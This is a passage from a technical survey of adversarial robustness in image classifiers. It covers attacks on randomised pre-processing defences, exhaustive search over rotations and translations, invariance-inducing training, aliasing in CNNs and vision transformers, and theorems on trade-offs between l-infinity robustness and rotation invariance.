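An attack with k steps and m random draws per step computes k × m gradients. Gao and colleagues tested whether ordinary PGD could do as well with the same number of gradients. They rotated 1,000 ImageNet images by random angles of up to 90 degrees either way and set ε to 8/255. Ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps of ordinary PGD both had a success rate of 100%.

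They then took five attacks from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and from Tramèr and colleagues, and switched the averaging off.

| Defence | Steps × draws, original attack | Success | Steps without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of internal units | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
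| k-winners-take-all units | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector based on noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Ordinary PGD succeeds because it makes a new random draw at every step, so a long run averages over draws anyway. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is positive in 70% of draws. In ten steps, PGD raises the value about seven times and lowers it about three times, so it moves a net four steps in the right direction. Small steps limit the damage from any single misleading draw. Gao and colleagues recommend more steps of a smaller size, although the attacks on rescaling and on pruning needed neither change. Of the defences in the table's five rows, only the crops and the rescaling randomly transform the image before classification, so the table provides limited evidence about pre-processing.

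Averaging over draws does help against defences with more randomness. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With a noise standard deviation σ of 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each reached a targeted success rate of 40.3% on ImageNet. Ordinary PGD reached 34.8% with 1,000 steps, which took the same amount of computation. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered the measured robust accuracy of another random defence by about 19 points at an ε of 8/255. But the number of steps stayed the same, so the stronger attack used four times as much computation, and adding steps instead might have lowered accuracy as much.

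An attack with averaging can still be much too weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) retrained BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it at an ε of 16/255. BaRT's designers had used small neural networks to approximate the gradients of its transformations. Attacking with those approximations left BaRT with 52.32% accuracy, while using exact gradients wherever they existed left it with 25.24%. Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned a similar defence to be as robust as possible. It kept 70.79% accuracy under the usual averaging attack and 85.46% under AutoAttack with averaging. Their own attack, which used a different loss and a better optimiser, reduced its accuracy to 6.34%.

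### Why accuracy under the randomness costs protection

A network F is invariant to its defence, a random transformation t_θ, if F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every setting θ. An attacker can then ignore the transformation and attack F directly, so the defence can make a difference only where the transformation changes the prediction. Many of those changes are mistakes, so designers train the network on transformed images to recover accuracy. In the research-blog summary *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues describe this training as teaching the network to ignore the pre-processing.

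They make the argument exact in a task where each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 for the positive class or −1 for the negative class. Without a defence, the best classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The attacker may move x by up to ε = 1. The best move is always towards the other class, whatever the random draw, so finding gradients is not a difficulty in this task.

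The defence adds a random number θ, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, to the input x, and the classifier predicts "positive" if x + θ exceeds a threshold k. The added mean shifts the class centres from −1 and 1 to 0 and 2. Before training, k is still 0, so half of the negative class gets the wrong label. Training moves k to 1, midway between the new centres. A majority vote over many draws of θ then cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier.

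The rate of invariance in this task is the share of inputs on which the defended and undefended classifiers agree. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of *correctly classified* inputs that stay correct under attack. The rates of invariance and the last column follow from their formulas.

| Classifier | Rate of invariance | Clean accuracy | Robust share of correct inputs | Robust share of all inputs |
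|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | n/a | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Defence, k = 0 | 75% | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Defence, k = 1 | 82% | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Defence, k = 1, majority vote | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The theorem generalises the table to other thresholds. As k approaches 1 from either side, the invariance rate and clean accuracy strictly increase, while the robust share of correct inputs strictly decreases. Adding the vote at k = 1 brings all three to the values in the last row. The proof differentiates each quantity with respect to k and checks the sign of the derivative.

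The last column suggests an even less favourable view of the defence than Gao and colleagues give. At ε = 1, moving the threshold gains exactly as many robust inputs in one class as it loses in the other, so the total stays at 50%. Robust accuracy as they measure it therefore equals 50% divided by clean accuracy, and the defence raises it only by misclassifying more inputs before the attack begins.

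At other values of ε, the robust share of all inputs does change with invariance. With ε = 0.5, it rises from 60.9% for the untrained defence to 63.8% after training and 69.1% with no defence. With ε = 1.5, it falls from 39.1% to 36.2% and then 30.9%. The theorem assumes ε = 1, so it doesn't establish a general conflict between invariance and robust accuracy measured over all inputs.

### Attacks before and after training on the transformations

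In their experiments on real images, Gao and colleagues took a ResNet-34 with 96.9% clean accuracy on Imagenette and added either a reduced BaRT, with one to six transformations, or randomised smoothing, with σ from 0.10 to 0.50. They attacked each defended network using Auto-PGD with 200 steps, no averaging and an ε of 8/255, then trained the network for 30 epochs on transformed images and repeated the attack. Each prediction was a majority vote over 500 draws.

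With BaRT, training raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Most of the protection disappeared before clean accuracy had fully recovered. With smoothing, an attack aimed at one particular wrong label almost never worked on untrained networks at σ of 0.3 or more, but became much more effective after training.

The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives exact figures for smoothing on CIFAR-10. The attack used 100 steps with 20 draws per step and tried to get every image classified as label 9. The success rate excludes images that already had that label.

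| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The untrained network with σ = 1.00 has clean accuracy no better than chance, although it looks perfectly robust if judged only by the attack's success rate. The noise probably pushes it towards the same few labels whatever the image shows, so it resists attacks for the same reason as the "frog" classifier. Its robust accuracy over all images was at most 10.1%, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was probably higher after training, but it can't be calculated from the success rate of an attack on one target label.

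Low invariance to the defence thus produced both the low attack success rate and the low accuracy. A robustness score and a rate of invariance are informative here only when read together and alongside the clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues contrast the random defence with adversarial training, which also lowers accuracy but makes the network itself more robust. Their result differs from the trade-off between ℓ∞ robustness and rotation invariance, which concerns networks without a random defence.

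### Taking the randomness away

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether randomness was the source of the protection by reusing the same random draws for every prediction. Under PGD, smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as smoothing with fresh noise once the vote included about five noisy copies of the input, which suggests that the protection did not come from randomness.

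Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noise. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising.

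The 88% was probably much too high. Gao and colleagues noted that DiffPure fits their account, since the added noise reduces invariance and the denoising restores it. They suspected that its designers had attacked it with too few steps and draws. They could not check this because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two later estimates for defences of this type, 46.84% under PGD with averaging and full gradients, and 16.8% in a deterministic test that controlled for the randomness. Both estimates support the suspicion, although even the lower one is well above zero.

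Newer random defences have had the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that one defence masked its gradients by using randomness and combining several predictions. Its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11% under the paper's adaptive attacks.

Randomness also lets an attacker resubmit the same altered image until the network misclassifies it. If a defended network classifies the image correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it does so 100 times in a row is 37%. Resubmitting an image to a deterministic network gains nothing, because the network gives the same answer every time.

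### Where the argument stops

Gao and colleagues tested at most six of BaRT's 25 transformations, and their theorem covers a single threshold on a line. They also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. They accept that randomness helps against an attacker who can make only a few queries and doesn't know the transformations. It helps less as the number of queries grows. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a version of Square Attack that averaged over repeated queries succeeded almost 80% of the time against a CIFAR-10 network with random noise on its input.

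They make another exception for randomised smoothing with a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move an image without changing the label that the network most often gives to its noisy copies. If there are two labels and the network gives the more common one with probability p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

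R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.13 for p = 0.6 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. The more stable the network's answer is under the noise, the larger the certified radius, which seems to contradict the trade-off.

The two results are based on different comparisons. Gao and colleagues' invariance argument compares the same network with and without its defence. Training on noise also changes the network, and can make it more robust than the original. This gain can't appear in their one-dimensional task, because its classifier is linear, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged. For other classifiers, smoothing can move the boundary between labels. A small shift of the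 image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so a label with a large majority before the shift keeps its majority afterwards. The proof that it does so relies on Gaussian noise and does not apply to BaRT's blurs and swirls.

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can also have one. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted only correct predictions in their certified accuracy, which on ImageNet was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the ℓ∞ ball with an ε of 8/255 contains perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of about 12. The certificates therefore don't cover that whole ball, so they are compatible with the successful attacks on smoothed networks that Gao and colleagues reported.

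## Rotations and translations tested by exhaustive search

Random defences rotate or shift an image to hinder an ℓ∞ attack, but an attacker can also use rotations and shifts to make a classifier fail. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues measured how often a classifier stays correct when an attacker can rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width.

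### A search over three parameters

A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker chooses the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. The shifts could be up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 24 pixels on ImageNet, whose images were 299 pixels wide. Moved pixels rarely land exactly on the new image's pixel grid, so the program interpolates, computing each new value as a weighted average of neighbouring ones. It fills the empty corners and edges with black.

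Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways to search for a harmful transformation. Applying one random transformation to each image measures average performance. A worst-of-k search tries k random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, neighbouring grid points are 1.5 pixels or 2 degrees apart. These searches need only the network's outputs, so gradient masking cannot cause them to miss mistakes.

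Exhaustive search is feasible for rotations and translations because they have only three parameters between them, but trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would require testing more than 10⁹²⁴ versions of the image.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml repeated the search on three CIFAR-10 networks with 7,500 grid points instead of 775. Accuracy fell by only another 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, so the upper bound from the smaller grid seems fairly tight.

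### Average and worst-case accuracy

The networks in this table had standard training. The gradient search was PGD on the angle and shifts, with 200 steps.

| Data | Clean | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

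On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps found about as many mistakes as a single random choice of angle and shift. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images, they found many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST also wide flat regions. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. In the ℓ∞ ball, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached nearly the same loss from any starting point. Engstrom and colleagues suspect the difference arises because rotations and translations have only three parameters. An attack that can change thousands of pixel values can presumably almost always find another direction in which the loss rises.

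On MNIST, grid accuracy is far below the accuracy under one random draw because most digits fail at only a few of the 775 grid points. About a tenth of the digits the network had classified correctly fail at a fifth or more of the points.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks have similar accuracy under one random draw, but their grid accuracies differ by almost 29 points. The results for ten draws suggest that this is because the CIFAR-10 errors are spread over a much larger share of the images. If every ImageNet photograph had the same independent 63.39% chance of being classified correctly on each draw, only 1% would be classified correctly on all ten. The measured figure is 47.83%, so the errors must be concentrated on certain photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 0.7%, and the measured figure is 20.13%.

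Testing rotations and shifts separately also misses many failures. On MNIST, grid accuracy was 89.80% for shifts alone and 70.98% for rotations alone, so at most 39% of the digits failed under one or the other. With both together, 74% failed, so at least 35% failed only under a combination. Networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training did no better than standard ones on MNIST and only slightly better on CIFAR-10.

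### Cropping and interpolation as possible causes

Rotating or shifting an image pushes parts of it out of the frame, so the network might fail only because part of the object is missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a black canvas large enough to hold every transformed version and trained new networks on these padded images. Grid accuracy was 6.55% on CIFAR-10, barely higher than without the canvas, and 15.38% on ImageNet, about half the earlier figure. Missing content therefore cannot explain most of the errors, though it seems to explain some, since the canvas raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy under shifts alone from 66.17% to 83.38%.

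Grid accuracy also depends on how the empty space in a transformed image is filled. A CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly transformed images with black filling had a grid accuracy of 59.87% when tested with black filling, but only 40.55% when the space was filled with a mirror image of the border. A network trained with mirrored filling had a grid accuracy of 41.46% with black filling and 53.95% with mirrored filling. Some of the invariance these networks learned was evidently specific to the type of filling in their training images.

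Interpolation slightly blurs an image, so it could still be the cause even with the canvas. Shifting the image by a whole number of pixels avoids interpolation. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shrank ImageNet photographs, placed each at a random position on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The move loses no content, and the only interpolation is in the initial shrinking, which is the same for both images. The predicted label still changed for up to about 30% of the photographs, depending on the network. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that the networks had never trained on small photographs in black frames, which may have made them unusually fragile.

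Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, also avoided the frames by cutting a window of 224 by 224 pixels from a larger photograph and moving the window by one pixel. They used only photographs whose main object stayed fully visible. They measured how often the label stayed the same under a random shift (consistency) and under the most harmful shift. They also scored the internal representation by its nearest neighbour among other images. A ResNet-50 changed its label on 5.5% of photographs under a random one-pixel shift and on 13.6% under the worst one. DINOv2, a much more accurate network with large-scale pretraining, changed its label on 2.4% and 6.6%, respectively.

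These failures do not require cropping of the object or interpolation. But one-pixel shifts reduce accuracy much less than 30-degree rotations do, so the experiments do not show how much interpolation contributes to the errors in the grid test.

### Training for the test

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift to every training image. Worst-of-10 training instead draws ten random transformations for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with random search in place of PGD. It takes about six times as long as standard training, whereas a full grid search at every step could take hundreds of times as long. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) likewise uses grid search only for testing, because of the computation it requires.

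| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |

On ImageNet, augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and barely raised worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. On MNIST, augmentation alone raised grid accuracy to 95.79%.

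Engstrom and colleagues also classified each test image by a vote over the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies. For a CIFAR-10 network with worst-of-10 training over a slightly wider range of transformations, voting raised grid accuracy from 71.15% to 81.52% and clean accuracy from 91.00% to 93.40%. For the standard network, it cut clean accuracy by 12 points and left grid accuracy below 8%. Training a network to handle the transformations used in a random defence removes the defence's apparent protection against ℓ∞ attacks, but such training helps here because the attack consists of the same transformations.

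Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving an image and its transformed copy different outputs. One version of their training loss is

L(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x) )

where x′ is a transformed copy of x, either drawn at random or found by a search, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the first term used the original image x instead, this would be TRADES with rotations and shifts in place of the ℓ∞ ball. Other versions penalise the squared difference between the two sets of logits.

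The table compares these methods with an equivariant network. A function is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. For example, rotating an image rotates its features. If the last layer then discards position and orientation, the predicted label is invariant. The CIFAR-10 network, G-ResNet44, is equivariant to shifts, mirror reflections and rotations by 90 degrees. The other networks in the table are ordinary ResNets with 32 layers.

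| Network and training | Clean | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| ResNet, augmentation and KL penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% |
| ResNet, worst of 10 | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| ResNet, worst of 10 and KL penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% |
| G-ResNet44, no added rotations | 93.39% | 16.85% |
| G-ResNet44, random rotations | 93.08% | 71.64% |

With worst-of-10 training, the penalty reduced the grid error from 28.83% to 22.53%, a relative reduction of 22%, in line with the paper's abstract, which gives about 20%. A network trained with the penalty on a single random transformation per image did slightly better than one trained without it on the worst of ten. Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, which makes the results look slightly too good, but the penalty helped over a wide range of λ values.

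The equivariant network did badly without added rotations, which is not surprising, since a guarantee for 90-degree turns does not cover a turn of 20 degrees. With random rotations in training, it beat the ordinary network with augmentation by 13 points and had the highest clean accuracy of the networks trained on rotations. The architecture seems to help, but the penalty helped more. Yang and colleagues left combining the two for future work.

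They also found that gradient search is much more useful in training than in testing. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.87% accuracy when PGD was used to search for harmful rotations and shifts, but only 69.74% under grid search. Yet the highest grid-search accuracy in their main comparison, 78.93%, came from a network trained with PGD-found examples and a KL penalty.

### When invariance costs no clean accuracy

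ℓ∞ training usually lowers clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that invariance to rotations and shifts doesn't have to, under certain assumptions. They divide all images that can occur in the data into transformation sets. Each set contains the versions of one scene that differ only by small rotations and shifts, and every image belongs to exactly one set. They also assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function that is constant on each set.

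The paper's first theorem states that the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss gives the same output for every image in a set. The worst-case loss for each image is the loss from the worst output in its set. If the outputs within a set differ, replacing them all with the single best one lowers this loss. Minimising the ordinary loss among invariant classifiers therefore also minimises the worst-case loss, which justifies the penalty.

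The second theorem also assumes that every image in a set has the same label probabilities. The best output for one image is then the best for all of them, so a classifier can give that output throughout the set without increasing its loss on clean images. The classifier with the lowest worst-case loss therefore also has the lowest clean loss. If the data also cover every image in each set and the loss meets a technical condition, the converse holds, and any classifier with the lowest clean loss must be invariant.

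ℓ∞ balls do not divide images into separate sets, because neighbouring balls overlap. Take three images that are identical except for one pixel, with values of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, and an ε of 8/255, or about 0.031. The middle image lies in the balls of both others, but those two lie outside each other's balls. A classifier that had to be constant on every ball would have to give the same label along any chain of such small steps, and a chain can lead from a cat to a dog. The true label changes somewhere along the way, so the assumption of constant labels fails too. Yang and colleagues note that the artificial problems in which ℓ∞ robustness conflicts with accuracy, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, lack unique sets of this kind.

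The rotation test doesn't fully meet the assumptions either. An image's position within its set is unknown, so the search covers 30 degrees in both directions from the image's current orientation. If the photograph was already tilted by 20 degrees, the search reaches 50, which may be well outside the set. The loss that Yang and colleagues minimise in practice is therefore only an upper bound on the one in the theorem. Labels may also change within a set. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) deals with models that answer questions about images, and it calls questions about where objects are a partial exception, since a rotation or shift can change the right answer.

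In the experiments, switching from standard training to worst-of-10 training with the KL penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but lowered it from 92.11% to 90.41% on CIFAR-10. House numbers naturally appear at many angles, so SVHN fits the coverage assumption better. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't contradict it, but the result shows that training for invariance can reduce clean accuracy on a real training set.

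### Whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss attribute convolutional networks' failures on shifted images to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of a filter's responses, for example every second one. If every response were kept, the networks should handle shifts without special training. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so when the image moves, the filter's responses move with it, and their average over all positions stays the same. Subsampling can change that average. Suppose a filter responds only when an ear is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps only even-numbered positions. If the image moves by one pixel, a response at an even-numbered position moves to an odd-numbered one and is discarded. In the network InceptionResNetV2, the layers together subsample by a factor of 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance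 for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

This distortion is called aliasing. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, shifted MNIST digits across the input of a small network that subsampled by a factor of two, three or four. Aliasing made accuracy peak whenever the shift was a multiple of that factor and fall in between.

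Testing only whole-pixel shifts can miss aliasing that appears between pixels, so Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts separately. They used XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. One modified version uses adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which chooses the positions to keep based on the image's content, so that they move with the image under a whole-pixel shift. The alias-free version filters out detail too fine for the remaining positions to represent. All shifts in the table are cyclic, so pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other.

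| Version | Clean | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Worst case, whole-pixel | Worst case, half-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| APS | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

APS keeps the same label under all the whole-pixel shifts tested, but half-pixel shifts change its label on 6% of the images, ten times as many as for the alias-free version.

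The two worst-case columns are harder to compare. Each covers 169 shifts, but the whole-pixel grid extends 6 pixels in each direction and the half-pixel grid only 3, which probably explains why the unmodified network scores slightly higher on the half-pixel grid. The half-pixel grid is also an easier test for APS, which gives the same output for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so an attacker has only four distinct cases to try. Michaeli and Soudry expect the accuracy of APS to fall further under other fractions of a pixel.

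Real cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, so they also moved a cropping window and tried interpolated shifts of up to one pixel. On both tests, the alias-free version had the highest worst-case accuracy of the networks compared, although its design doesn't guarantee invariance to such shifts. Training it took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the unmodified network on the same machine.

Shifman and Weiss offer a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every smaller crop of the image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. After a one-pixel shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same input. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of photographs whose predicted label changed under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.11% to 82.43%.

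## How training against ℓ∞ attacks changes rotation invariance

In the grid test, ℓ∞ adversarial training gave networks little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, argue that this training makes a network less invariant to rotation, and that training on rotated images makes it more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. They trained networks to be increasingly robust in one way and measured how robust they were in the other. *Can we have it all?*, the 2021 NeurIPS version, adds a method for training for both kinds of robustness.

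### Varying one kind of robustness and measuring the other

Kamath and colleagues trained one series of networks on images rotated by random angles, increasing the maximum rotation from 0 to 180 degrees in either direction in steps of 30 degrees. They trained other networks on randomly shifted images, or on images both rotated and shifted. The networks included ordinary convolutional and rotation-equivariant ones, and the datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels).

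The other series used PGD adversarial training with increasing values of ε, up to 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Kamath and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with TRADES.

To measure invariance, they rotated each test image by a random angle between −θ and θ and recorded the rate of invariance as θ grew from 0 to 180 degrees. This is an average-case test, unlike grid search. To measure ℓ∞ robustness, they recorded the share of images whose predicted label stayed the same under PGD. Every curve starts at 100% on both measures because an unperturbed image keeps its predicted label. Accuracy plots showed the same trends.

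As networks were trained on larger rotations, they kept their labels under progressively more rotations but fewer PGD attacks, and the equivariant networks behaved the same way. Training with a larger ε improved resistance to PGD but progressively lowered the rates of invariance to rotations, shifts and combinations of the two.

Few of the curves have reported values. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 fell from about 65% for a network trained without rotations to about 20% for one trained on rotations of all angles. The average ℓ2 distance DeepFool needed to cause a mistake fell from about 5 to below 4. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on all angles lost more than half its robustness at an ε of only 2/255.

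There are two reasons to be cautious about the MNIST figures. First, 65% accuracy is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) tested an ordinary MNIST network that kept 2.18% accuracy under PGD and 0% under a stronger attack, so PGD may have missed many mistakes on the unrotated network. Second, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. A network that trains on all angles has to tell apart digits that look almost the same, which could bring its decision boundary closer to them for reasons unrelated to any general trade-off.

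*Can we have it all?* gives exact accuracies for some networks. The table compares standard training with PGD training at ε = 8/255. "Rotated" means accuracy after one random rotation of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Network and data | Clean, standard | Clean, PGD training | Rotated, standard | Rotated, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.89% | 80.08% | 33.99% | 33.07% |
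| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.44% | 83.72% | 35.35% | 33.50% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.93% | 56.27% | 20.27% | 19.44% |

PGD training lowered these networks' accuracy by less than two points on rotated images and by 10 to 19 points on clean ones. This loss of spatial accuracy over the full range of angles is much smaller than the title *You can't have it all* suggests. The rate of invariance may have fallen by more, since it also includes images that the network misclassifies.

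Apart from the DeepFool distances, every ℓ∞ result in the two versions comes from PGD, usually with ten steps on CIFAR-10. Kamath and colleagues also tried 100 shorter steps, which lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained VGG16 from 45.05% to 43.27%. For a VGG16 also trained on rotations, accuracy fell from 33.11% to 32.71%. These drops are too small to explain the gap between the two networks, but changing the number of steps cannot reveal gradient masking.

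### A theorem with an unreachable limit

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for artificial data, adapting work by Tsipras and colleagues on robustness and accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d weak features and one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The t-th weak feature is normally distributed with mean 2c_t·y/√d and standard deviation 1, where the c_t are a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. A single weak feature is almost useless, but a classifier that knows the pattern can combine them all and be right about 97.7% of the time.

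A rotation shifts the weak features cyclically by a multiple of m places and leaves x₀ fixed, just as rotating an image leaves its centre pixel in place. The ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by up to 4/√d, which is just enough to negate the mean of each weak feature, so that together the weak features indicate the wrong label.

The theorem in the 2020 version assumes that a classifier has an accuracy of at least 1 − η under every attack of this size. Its accuracy S on randomly rotated inputs then satisfies

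(1 − m/d)(1 − η) ≤ S ≤ 1 − (m/d)(1 − ηp/(1 − p)).

Kamath and colleagues let p approach 1/2 and η approach 0. Both bounds then approach 1 − m/d, which is 50% when m = d/2. In that case, a classifier with near-perfect ℓ∞ robustness would do no better than guessing on rotated inputs.

No classifier can come near this limit. Changing nothing is one of the allowed attacks, so the assumption implies a clean accuracy of at least 1 − η. But the proof shows that clean accuracy is at most ηp/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

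1 − η ≤ ηp/(1 − p), which simplifies to η ≥ 1 − p.

When p is near 1/2, η must therefore be at least about 1/2. With p = 1/2, m = d/2 and η at its smallest possible value of 1/2, the theorem allows any accuracy between 25% and 75% on rotated inputs, which rules out very little.

The published version does not repair this. Its main text has a new theorem without the limit, but the supplement to *Can we have it all?* keeps the old one together with the remark about η approaching 0. If A is the accuracy under attack, the new theorem amounts to

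A ≤ 1 − S(1 − p)/p.

This inequality holds, but it concerns accuracy on rotated inputs, not invariance to rotation. Rotations do not move x₀, and if d is large, the attack is too small to change its sign. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ therefore has accuracy p on clean, attacked and rotated inputs, and its rate of invariance to rotation is 100%. No classifier has accuracy above p under attack, so in this task one of the classifiers most robust to ℓ∞ changes is also perfectly invariant to rotation.

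A step in the proof of the old theorem supports the same conclusion. The attacker can give unrotated inputs exactly the distribution of rotated ones by shifting each mean by up to 4/√d. Rotation therefore never hurts a classifier more than the strongest ℓ∞ attack does, so S is always at least as large as A.

The new theorem establishes a conflict between ℓ∞ robustness and high accuracy. With p = 0.6, a classifier that is right on 97% of rotated inputs can be right on at most 35% under attack, whereas a classifier that uses only x₀ is right on 60% in both cases. Tsipras and colleagues had already proved this conflict for unrotated inputs.

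### A robust feature that a shift can hide

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) use nearly the same data but let the spatial attacker move the strong feature. They arrange the features in a grid, like pixels. The strong feature x₀ follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, for a constant α, and the weak features have mean αy/√d and standard deviation 1. An ℓ∞ attacker may change each value by up to 2α/√d. A spatial attacker may move x₀ to any of N positions, for example 49 if shifts can be up to 3 pixels in each direction. Moving the weak features makes no difference because they all have the same distribution.

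With α = 2 and d = 10,000, the weak features have means of ±0.02 and the ℓ∞ limit is 0.04. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | Shift of up to 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the value at the usual position of x₀ | 97.7% | 97.3% | about 0% |
| Sign of the sum of all values outside the 49 positions | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

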